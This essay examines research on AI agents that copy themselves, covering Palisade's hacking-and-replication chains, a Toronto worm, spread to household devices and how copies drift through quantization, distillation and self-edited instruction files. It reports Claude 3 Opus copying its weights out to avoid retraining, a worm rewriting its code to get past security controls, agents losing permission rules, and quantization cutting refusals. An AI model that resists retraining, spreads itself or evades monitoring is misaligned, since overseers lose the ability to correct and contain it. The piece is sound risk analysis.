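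Air and colleagues also ran a chain without restarts. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the next one to India. Each agent passed on the original prompt and started its successor. The chain completed all four stages three times in a row, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, before the researchers stopped it. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The researchers had also set up the addresses so that the same prompt would work at every step.

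### Were the copies the same?

Palisade counted a copy as successful if the new model answered requests, so a copy with a few damaged weights could pass. Hintze instead counted how many offspring of his tiny models were exact copies.

Some evidence suggests that Palisade's copies behaved like their parents. Excluding refusals, agents started from copies found the next target in every run at the second and third steps, and took control of it in more than 90 per cent of those runs. The rate of producing working copies fell from 19 per cent to 9 and then 6, but each step used a different target, so the decline could reflect worse copies or harder targets. Separating these explanations would have required testing the original and its later copies on the same target.

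The copies had different setups because agents chose different folders, start-up scripts and settings each time. In some runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent also downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of sending the files it already had. This should make no difference if the model is unmodified, but if an earlier agent had retrained it, the next copy would get the public version and lack the changes.

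### Planted weaknesses and large files

The most common objection to the Palisade study is that its targets were too easy. Each had one planted weakness and none of the defences that companies normally use, and the passwords the agent needed were stored where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent where the target was. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even a medium level of monitoring might make the results look far less frightening. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy and say their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. That seems fair for the copying, but a real agent would have to manage both the break-in and the copying.

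Another objection is that the model files are large enough for a transfer to be noticed. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes and takes 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said such transfers would look suspicious on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI routinely move large model files and that their agents used several different transfer methods. Both can be right, since a 119-gigabyte transfer is ordinary in a data centre that trains models but very unusual in accountants' offices, few of which have the hardware to run the model.

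### A worm that plans its own attacks

A worm can infect machines that don't run a model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the University of Toronto around a freely available model that fits on a single large GPU (the kind of processor that runs most language models). Copies on machines with a GPU can run the model, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to copies that can run it. Unlike older worms, which spread by methods fixed in advance, this one works out how to attack each machine on arrival.

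The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. Each run lasted seven days, without human help. On average, the worm identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The copies formed up to seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent; the higher figure is 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of the machines with an identified weakness that it went on to take over.)

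The Toronto criterion for a copy was stricter than Palisade's in that the worm had to transfer its code, install the software it needed and start an independent agent, which the researchers confirmed by examining the machines directly. It was looser in that every copy in the main runs used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the worm did not have to set up its own model. In a separate test of full copying, including the model, the worm succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

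Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to represent computers with GPUs. An average run outside the laboratory could therefore have produced at most 5 copies with their own model, and about 15 that depended on those copies or on machines elsewhere. The designers planned for this by redirecting questions to another GPU when one became unavailable.

The researchers also wrote tools in advance to do much of the copying, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install software on its own. The tools packed the code, installed what it needed and started the new agent, and the model stepped in when something went wrong. With these tools, the worm produced a working copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. Palisade's agents, which had to work out the steps themselves, often failed at this stage. A rogue agent without such tools would have to write them once, and its copies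 could then inherit them.

The Toronto worm also sometimes rewrote parts of its own code after failed attempts or to get around a machine's security controls, though nobody had told it to improve its code. The researchers stopped treating its activity logs as reliable because the program that wrote them might have changed. If an altered agent copied its modified code to the next machine, the new agent would inherit the modification. A test that checks only whether the new agent is running would still count that copy as a success.

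The network was again easy to attack. Every machine had at least one weakness and none ran active security software, although the researchers had deliberately given the worm no means of hiding. The worm still spread slowly. The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then levelled off as the machines that were easy to infect ran out. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours, compared with 17 minutes for Drexler's assembler.

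### Televisions and smart ovens

Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked at much weaker hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* examines whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. Owners rarely secure these devices well, and nobody could switch off all the copies from one place.

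The researchers tested the stages in separate experiments. In one, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, an agent had to spread across eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B on them, another company's model with about a ninetieth as many parameters.

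As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, the model that did the work copied a different model instead of itself. GLM-5.2 could complete the sequence but was too large for the devices, and none of the models that fit could complete it. Models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Zhou and Freeman project that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small models able to replicate may follow soon after. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* made a slightly stronger claim, warning that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The study came out on 12 October 2026, and its projection has not yet been confirmed. The projection extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which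 combines results from many general benchmarks, so a model could reach the required score and still fail to replicate. A direct test would check whether a model of under 30 billion parameters can install itself on such devices, and whether the copy can do the same.

Even a capable small model would run slowly on television boxes. Fifteen boxes working together ran the 26-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly 17 words a minute. At the speeds measured on these boxes, setting up a new copy would take about 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked machines, contained about two million devices at its peak. Two million infected boxes would provide as much computing power for the model as 40 H100s, a GPU common in data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the traffic between boxes sharing a model would also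 make them easy to detect.

### Copying with and without instructions

In all of these experiments, people either told the agent to copy itself or built it to do so. Other tests have looked at whether agents would copy themselves without direct instructions. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half of the models tried to replicate themselves while managing a group of machines under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services an agent is supposed to maintain. Making more copies is a sensible way to keep a service running, so copying in this setting does not necessarily indicate a wish to survive.

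Some results are harder to explain as a model doing its assigned work. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its own weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. But the researchers had created the motive and the opportunity. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although success rates on replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

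How the first copy came about may not matter much for the later steps of the argument. In Palisade's chain of copies, each copy received the original prompt, including the instruction to spread, from its parent. A person could start a lineage like this and lose control of it, and it would continue without any agent having decided on its own to replicate.

### How far copies could spread

In 2024, METR analyzed "rogue replication", in which a population of AI agents acquires resources and avoids being shut down. The researchers disagreed about whether such a population would reach a dangerous scale. Laboratory success rates alone cannot predict this, because growth also depends on how many attempts an agent can make before somebody stops it.

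If an agent tries to copy itself *n* times in its lifetime, and a share *p* of those attempts produce a copy that can do the same, it leaves *n* × *p* such copies on average. The population grows only if this number is greater than one. At Qwen3.5-122B's 6 per cent success rate on Palisade's third step, an agent would need at least 17 attempts. If refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 1.4 per cent and the agent would need about 70.

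A program could make either number of attempts quickly. Air and colleagues report that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so 70 attempts would take at most three days, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. On these figures alone, the population would grow. But the calculation assumes that the agent can always find another machine as easy to copy itself to as the ones in the laboratory. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that the agent can reach and break into. Only a small share of the servers connected to the internet have such GPUs. An agent that can find only five such machines cannot try 17 different ones, however long it goes undetected.

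An agent could rent machines instead of breaking into them, but it would need money and an identity that the provider will accept. The models in *RepliBench* struggled with identity checks. Price is less of an obstacle for small models. When Palisade did its tests, a machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B cost one to two dollars an hour, and one for Qwen3.5-122B cost five to eight.

A rogue agent running on one of the most capable models would have the most trouble copying itself, because it would have to get the model's weights out of the company that owns it and then find hardware powerful enough to run them. Air and colleagues suggest that the agent could get around this by switching to another model or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Either method would let it run on many more machines, but its first copies would already differ from it, even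 if every file arrived intact.

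## Where errors enter the copy of an AI agent

The simplest objection to the idea that AI agents could mutate is that computers copy files exactly. Hintze raised this objection about weight files, and it also applies to text files. The largest model file that Palisade's agents installed was 119 gigabytes, or about 950 billion bits, and an ordinary transfer normally delivers every bit unchanged.

Computers detect copying errors with checksums, which are short numbers calculated from all the bits in a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit checksum for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different checksum. The sender calculates the checksum before the transfer, and the receiver recalculates it from the file that arrives. If the two checksums differ, the receiver requests the file again. The chance that a randomly damaged file has the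 right checksum is about one in 10⁷⁷.

Cells copy DNA much less accurately. According to *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, a human cell has to copy 12.8 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, before it divides. The copying enzymes insert a wrong letter about once in 100,000, which would mean roughly 120,000 errors per division. They also proofread, removing letters they have just mismatched, which reduces the errors to about 1,280, or some 600 in each new cell. A separate repair system then corrects all but about one per cell. *Fidelity of DNA replication* gives a wider range for proofreading, saying it improves accuracy 100 to 1,000 times. Microbes have far less DNA to copy, and *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* puts their rate at 0.003 to 0.004 mutations per genome, so about one copy in 300 has a mutation.

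A file transfer that is checked for errors almost always produces an exact copy. If a computer copied the 119-gigabyte file only as accurately as a human cell copies its DNA, each copy would contain about 75 errors, counting each DNA letter as two bits.

Checksums and other error checks can catch errors made while an agent's file is being transferred, but they compare a copy only with its immediate parent. They miss any error already in the parent's file, and any change the parent made by shrinking, retraining or rewriting the file before copying it.

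### Flipped bits

High-energy particles and ageing chips occasionally turn a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. If this happens in a weight file on disk, every later copy of that file contains the error. An error in a GPU's working memory disappears when the model restarts, unless the agent has already saved the model from memory.

A single flipped bit usually has little effect. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three models with roughly 4 to 8.5 billion parameters and gave them 13 kinds of test. Errors in the weights lowered average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by up to 5 points on programming tests.

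The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. A 16-bit weight has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by at most 0.1%, but flipping the first bit of the exponent makes it 65,536 times larger or smaller.

This is probably why random errors are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), the researchers flipped 0.03 per cent of the bits in the main weights of OPT-125M, a very small language model, or roughly 200,000 bits. In most of 500 trials, the model predicted text about as well as before, but in 26 it failed badly. The researchers replayed the errors from some of the failed trials one by one and found single bits that could cause the failure alone.

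Larger models tolerate more flipped bits. In attacks simulated in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), flipping 5,000 bits cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4.8 per cent, while a 70-billion-parameter model still scored 58.4 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.7 per cent after 500 flips and 15.3 per cent after 5,000. But the unprotected language models in *SANAI* (2026) did no better than guessing when 1 per cent of their bits were flipped at random. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, that is more than a billion flips.

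The researchers chose the number of flips in all these experiments, so the results show how much damage a model can tolerate but don't measure how often damage occurs. Even at 75 errors per copy, the rate for human DNA, a lineage would need 67 successive copies to accumulate 5,000 flips. Many machines also have error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flip, although Huang and colleagues note that not every GPU has it throughout. Copies inherit errors in the weight file, but these errors probably build up too slowly to matter compared with the changes that agents make themselves.

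### Rounding the weights to fit a smaller machine

An agent that moves to a smaller machine may have to shrink its model first. Quantization does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. Palisade's 119-gigabyte file contained 122 billion parameters at about one byte each, so it was probably already a reduced-precision version.

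*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the formulas for a common method. The software divides the weights into groups, typically of 64 or 128, and lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of each group. For a weight w and N bits:

h = (max − min) / (2^N − 1)

z = −round(min / h)

q = round(w / h) + z

ŵ = h · (q − z)

Here h is the spacing of the grid, and z shifts the numbering so that q runs from 0 to 2^N − 1. The file stores q for each weight, along with h and z for the group. The model calculates with ŵ, the grid point nearest to the original weight.

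If a group's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 and are stored at 4 bits, the spacing is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and z is 8. A weight of 0.234 becomes q = 10, and the copy uses 0.2 instead.

Rounding the copy again in the same way changes nothing. The smallest and largest weights are still −0.8 and 0.7, so the grid is the same, and 0.2 is already on it. A lineage that keeps to one format therefore loses precision only once, however many times it copies itself. Changing the format can do more damage because the new grid's points are in different places. The documentation for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, warns in the version Debian distributes that quantizing an already quantized model can severely reduce its quality. A 4-bit copy cannot recover the original weights from its own file, even if it later reaches a large machine.

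A quantized model usually seems about as capable as the original, but it may behave differently. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies have measured whether they still refuse after quantization. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At 8 bits, only 7 to 35 per cent of replies matched the original model's word for word, but the share of harmful replies stayed about the same.

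At 4 bits, two of the models changed in opposite directions. When Kaya forced replies to begin with a few compliant words, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent before rounding. (Human labels on a sample showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.) Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), down from 45.0 per cent. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

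Kaya then tested whether any change to the weights as large as the rounding errors would have had these effects. Random changes of that size shifted the models' behaviour by a few points in either direction and averaged out near zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed behaviour roughly in proportion. So the particular pattern of errors caused the change.

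Quantization is an odd sort of mutation because two agents that shrink the same model with the same program and settings will generally get the same altered model. A hundred agents could therefore acquire the same change without inheriting it from one another, whereas random mutations in a hundred bacteria would nearly all be different.

The changes can be much larger than the ones Kaya found. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The worst was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the GPTQ format. The largest change for any model in each format, according to the language model that judged the replies, was:

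| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

Three formats in this table have the same nominal number of bits but very different effects. Q4_K_M was the mildest, and Kaya's results agree: it changed neither of the two models that other 4-bit formats had changed. Each study has a single author and covers only small models (7 billion parameters at most), which may be easier to disturb than the models a capable rogue agent would use. Earlier findings suggest the problem extends beyond refusals. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), quantized models have recovered up to 83 per cent of the sensitive information that developers had trained them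 to forget.

Rounding could change how often a copy refuses, and so how well it spreads, without anyone intending it. In Palisade's tests, refusals cut Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19 to 7 per cent. If a rounded version refused 20 percentage points less often and was otherwise equally capable, the rate would rise to about 11 per cent. A rounded version that refused more often, like Kaya's Llama, would spread less.

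### Swapping or retraining the model

An agent can also leave its model behind and install a different one, as Palisade's Claude and GPT agents did with Qwen. This is the largest change to the weights, and later copies inherit it because they install the new model in turn. The swap discards all the flipped bits, rounding errors and extra training that the lineage had accumulated in its weights, and only the text files carry over.

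Fine-tuning can carry over more than that. *persona self replication experiment*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, tried it with an "awakened" AI character from Reddit that talked a great deal about recursion and becoming. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it readily adopted the character. They then asked the character what a successor should preserve. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the character produced 50 sample conversations, and the researchers used only these to train fresh copies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

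To see what had entered the weights, the researchers removed the character's instructions and asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. The preference score is the rating for the character minus the average rating for the other six.

| Model | Preference for the character |
|---|---|
| Fresh GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| Parent (GPT-4o after the first training) | +0.88 |
| Successor on GPT-4o | +1.38 |
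| Fresh Llama | +0.25 |
| Successor on Llama | +0.42 |

The GPT-4o successor scored higher than its parent, while the Llama successor barely differed from an untrained Llama. In a second test, the models had the character's instructions again, and the parent had to pick which of two answers was its own. When the other answer came from the GPT-4o successor, the parent was right 29 times out of 50, which is close to guessing.

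That is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because with 50 questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 71 per cent. When the parent compared its answers with those of an untrained GPT-4o that had only read the instructions, it picked its own only 11 times out of 50. It could tell the two apart but usually mistook the other model's answers for its own. The researchers had also rewritten the judging prompt after an earlier version favoured exaggerated performances of the character. If agents chose the successors that seemed most like themselves, later generations might become exaggerated versions of the original.

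Changes from fine-tuning accumulate, unlike those from a model swap, because each round starts from the weights left by the last. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that nobody can precisely reverse a change to the weights, whereas an edit to a text file is easy to undo. An agent could keep a backup of the old weights, but that means storing another full copy of the file.

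### Learning from the parent's answers

In distillation, the parent answers a large number of questions, and the new agent, called the student, learns to imitate the answers without receiving the parent's weights. The student is often a smaller model. In von Neumann's terms, this is like building a machine by watching another one work, without having its description. A temporary quirk in the parent's behaviour, which an ordinary copy would not inherit, can then become permanent in the student.

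Distillation also loses any behaviour that is missing from the parent's answers in the training set. Suppose the parent asks its user for permission in one of every 1,000 answers, and the student trains on 1,000 answers. The training set has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of this habit. Unless the student learns the habit elsewhere, its own students cannot learn it from its answers either. With 10,000 answers, the chance of losing the habit this way falls to about one in 22,000.

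This problem is a form of model collapse. When each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, rare kinds of output tend to disappear and the models get worse. The harm might be small if the agent trains only a few successors on large samples, or if the training data includes answers from the original agent. A long lineage repeatedly distilled from small samples would be much more vulnerable.

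Traits can also get through when the answers seem to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls, which makes it the teacher.
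2. The teacher produces unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to owls.
4. A student, which starts from the same model without the instruction, trains on what is left.

The student comes to prefer owls, although it was trained only on numbers. The preference was in the teacher's instructions but is now in the student's weights, so later copies of those weights would have it even if somebody deleted the original instruction.

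*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls pushes the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar push. This would help explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, since the same direction probably means something else in another model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that the effect does not occur between different models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that newer work has found some transfer when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

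The review also distinguishes subliminal learning from model collapse, partly because an inherited trait need not make the student worse at anything. A successor in a lineage of agents could therefore pass every test of ability while having a preference that nobody chose to give it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering training data by meaning may not be enough to control which traits a student inherits.

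### Agents made of text

In the March 2026 LessWrong post *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax argued that agents could spread without copying any weights. The post is about agents like those of OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular early that year. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the text files that define such an agent. One of them, SOUL.md, contains the agent's personality, values and style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

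The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, or some 8,000 words. Researcher eggsyntax estimates that even with a long history attached, they would rarely exceed a millionth of the size of a large language model's weights. To reproduce, the agent uploads these files to another server and installs OpenClaw there from the public download. It also needs access to a language model, which a company can supply over the internet. Hosting can be free at first, but the agent would eventually need money.

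Such an agent mutates whenever it adds a line to its personality file or its history. It can change quite a lot and still function, since a language model can work with instructions that are clumsy, repetitive or partly wrong. eggsyntax also expects these agents to split and combine freely. One agent could copy another's notes on earning money and keep its own instructions for everything else, so its descendants would inherit from both.

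Some replies to the post questioned whether the text is the agent. One reader objected that a character usually comes from the weights and the prompt together. Another thought that Claude has a fairly narrow range of characters whatever its instructions, so editing the instructions would change less than it seems. *persona self replication experiment* similarly notes that pasting a character's prompt into a different model often fails to produce the same character.

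These objections would matter a lot to someone who wanted an old companion back. They matter less for replication, because a copy with a different personality still continues the lineage if it follows the instruction to spread. A new model that refuses that instruction is a problem for the lineage.

Other commenters disagreed about how such agents would evolve. One expected agents to work out which changes would help them operate better and launch copies with those changes, so that their descendants would quickly fill every nearby niche. eggsyntax was less sure, because many evolutionary lineages die out and the outcome depends on how well the average altered copy does compared with its parent.

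A commenter who was running an OpenClaw agent saw practical obstacles, because good results required an expensive model and the agent hardly ever acted without asking permission. The commenter expected the danger to become more serious in six to nine months, once freely available models had caught up. eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm during 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start.

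### Accidents and deliberate changes

Flipped bits are random errors, and so are the mistakes a model makes when it retypes a file instead of using the computer's copy command. Quantization and model swaps are usually deliberate, but most of their effects on behaviour are unintended. For example, an agent that shrinks its model to fit on a machine can also make the model refuse less often without intending to.

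Text and code are where an agent can most easily change itself on purpose. According to Bau Lab, its OpenClaw agents continually install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of self-modification with the formula

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where θ is the agent's whole state (weights, text, tools and internal design), τ is what happened to it during a step, and r is the feedback it received. The function f, which decides how the agent changes, can itself be part of θ. An agent could therefore edit the rules by which it edits itself, and its copies would inherit the new rules.

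Deliberate editing weakens Drexler's argument that designed machines are too brittle to evolve. An agent that understands its own code can make several matching changes at once and test the result before copying it, whereas random errors would have to produce all of those changes in one copy. The Toronto worm rewrote its own code, which shows that agents will sometimes attempt such edits without anyone asking.

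Edits can still introduce errors. An agent might shorten its instructions to save money and accidentally drop a rule about asking permission. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of losing that rule, and every agent in a lineage rewrites its instructions once before copying them. After 100 generations, only about 37 per cent of lineages would still have the rule. A copy that has lost it may get more done.

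Outsiders can also write to these files. Lin and colleagues planted 40 pieces of malicious content in Hermes, an agent framework designed to modify itself. All 40 persisted through the route it uses to update itself. When its security scanner was applied to that route, it blocked only one. An agent that later copied its files would pass the planted content on to the new agent.

Edited instructions, code and memory are probably the most important source of inherited differences, though this judgement depends more on how these files work than on measured mutation rates. An agent can edit the files many times a day with almost no effort, and most edits leave it working. The edits build up and, unlike changes to the weights, survive when the agent moves to another model. Quantization and model swaps come next for an agent that carries its own weights, since either can change behaviour sharply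 in one step, and random bit errors come last.

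## How many copying errors a lineage can survive

A lineage needs some errors to evolve, but too many will destroy whatever made it good at copying itself. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen, who was studying the origin of life, calculated how long a self-copying molecule could be before errors overwhelmed it. His calculation works for any string of symbols that makes copies of itself, so it also covers text files and model weights.

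### Eigen's error threshold

Suppose the original is L symbols long, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u. The original makes s copies in the time a mutant makes one.

1. A copy gets one symbol right with probability 1 − u, so it gets all of them right with probability Q = (1 − u)^L.
2. For every copy a mutant makes, the original makes s copies, of which sQ are exact.
3. Mutants produce only mutants. A rare original therefore gains ground on them only if sQ > 1.
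4. Taking logarithms gives −L·ln(1 − u) < ln s. For small u, −ln(1 − u) is almost exactly u, so the condition becomes uL < ln s.

The product uL is the average number of errors per copy. If the original copies itself twice as fast as its mutants, ln s is 0.69, so it can survive up to about 0.69 errors per copy. If it copies itself ten times as fast, the limit rises only to 2.3.

The same reasoning gives the original's eventual share of the population, (sQ − 1)/(s − 1). For s = 2:

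| Average errors per copy | Exact copies | Original's eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0 |

The original sequence is already in the minority at 0.3 errors per copy, well below the threshold. Above the threshold, selection no longer keeps the population near that sequence, and the population drifts.

The derivation assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate in every symbol, that the population is unlimited, and that no mutant turns back into the original. The last assumption is fairly safe, since *Variational ansatz for quasispecies in the Eigen model* (2010) calculates that, for s = 2, such reversals are negligible below the threshold. The derivation also assumes, less realistically, that all mutants are equally bad, however many errors they carry. In *Rigorous mathematical analysis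 of the quasispecies model*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) warn that the simple formula holds only in that case and that some populations have no sharp threshold.

Losing the original is also different from dying out, a distinction that *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) stresses. Suppose an original makes six copies and a mutant makes three, but only 40 per cent of the original's copies are exact. If the mutants' own errors do no further harm, originals multiply by 2.4 each generation and mutants by 3. The original's share of the population falls towards zero while its numbers keep growing. A population goes extinct only when its best type leaves fewer than one working copy of itself.

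In Hintze's simplest lineage of tiny language models, about 72 per cent of the offspring were exact copies and the rest were broken, so there were no working mutants to displace the original. The lineage could survive as long as each parent made more than about 1.4 offspring on average.

### A text file and a weight file

If an agent defined by 50,000 characters of instructions and memory copies itself twice as fast as its mutants, the original version can persist only if the error rate stays below 0.69/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000 characters. Ordinary file copying makes far fewer errors than that. But if a model retyped the files and got one character in 10,000 wrong, it would make five errors per copy on average. Fewer than 1 per cent of its copies would be exact, and the original would have to copy itself almost 150 times as fast as its mutants to persist.

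Deliberate edits have a larger effect. If an agent adds a line to its notes before every copy, Q is zero, and no advantage can preserve the exact original. This may not hurt the lineage, because most of the text probably has little to do with copying. If only 500 of the 50,000 characters affect copying, the lineage can keep those 500 intact at error rates up to 1.4 in 1,000.

The formula also applies to individual passages. Bull and colleagues expect a population with a high mutation rate to lose every part of its sequence except those whose loss would reduce fitness enough. Suppose a 200-character passage makes an agent 1 per cent better at spreading. Selection can preserve it only if the error rate is below ln 1.01/200, or about 5 errors per 100,000 characters. A rule that tells the agent to ask permission before spending money may not help it spread at all. If so, s is 1 and ln s is zero,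 so selection cannot preserve the rule at any error rate, and it lasts only as long as agents happen to copy it correctly and don't edit it.

The limit looks far stricter for weights. Palisade's 119-gigabyte file contains about 950 billion bits. If every bit mattered and s = 2, the error rate would have to stay below about 7 in 10 trillion per bit. DNA-like accuracy would produce 75 errors per copy, roughly a hundred times too many.

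Two things change this result. One is that, with checksums, u counts only the errors that escape the check, and practically none do.

Also, most bits hardly matter. In the *Rotated Robustness* experiment, flipping about 200,000 random bits made a very small language model fail in 26 of 500 trials. If a single bit caused each failure, about one bit in four million was critical. At the same proportion, a 119-gigabyte file would have about 250,000 critical bits, and the limit would rise to about 3 errors per million bits. This is a rough guess, since a large model may have a different share of critical bits. It also ignores accumulating damage. At that error rate, every copy would acquire more than two million new flips and pass them all on to its descendants.

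### Chance losses in small populations

In a small population, the original can disappear even below the error threshold. If a population has room for 20 agents, s is 2, and 60 per cent of the original's copies are exact, the formula above gives about four originals. Each place in the next generation then has a 20 per cent chance of going to an original, so the chance that none does is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Over a few hundred generations, the original will very probably disappear. With 2,000 places, the chance of losing it in any one generation is too small to matter.

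Once the original is gone, the best remaining agents have at least one error, and chance can eliminate them too. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed this out for asexual organisms. Felsenstein later named the process "Muller's ratchet", according to *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations*. Each click of the ratchet is the loss of the class with the fewest errors.

Michael Lynch and colleagues described in 1993 how the ratchet can end in extinction through a feedback called mutational meltdown. As harmful errors build up, individuals leave fewer offspring and the population shrinks. Chance then has more influence on which individuals reproduce, so harmful errors spread more easily and the population shrinks further. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, calculated how long a population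 takes to die out this way, because doctors might use drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate to wipe out an infection.

The evidence is better for the ratchet than for complete meltdown. *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* lists laboratory experiments in which RNA molecules, viruses, bacteria and yeast decayed in this way. A small population also has fewer chances to produce a helpful mutation. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* calls this "mutational drought" and describes it as the more important cause of decline.

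A young lineage of rogue agents could easily be this small. The Toronto worm reached only about 20 machines in a week. But unlike bacteria, agents can keep an untouched copy of the original files and restore it, or download a public model again. An agent can also replace a damaged file with another agent's good one. These repairs help only with changes that an agent recognises as damage. An agent that has shortened its instructions and thinks the new version is better has no reason to restore the old one.

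### When slower copiers win

How much harm an error does can matter as much as how often errors happen. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) compares two hypothetical strains that copy themselves equally fast and make errors in half their offspring. One in ten altered offspring still works in strain A, and one in five in strain B. Out of every 100 offspring, 55 therefore work in A and 60 in B, so B grows about 9 per cent faster per generation.

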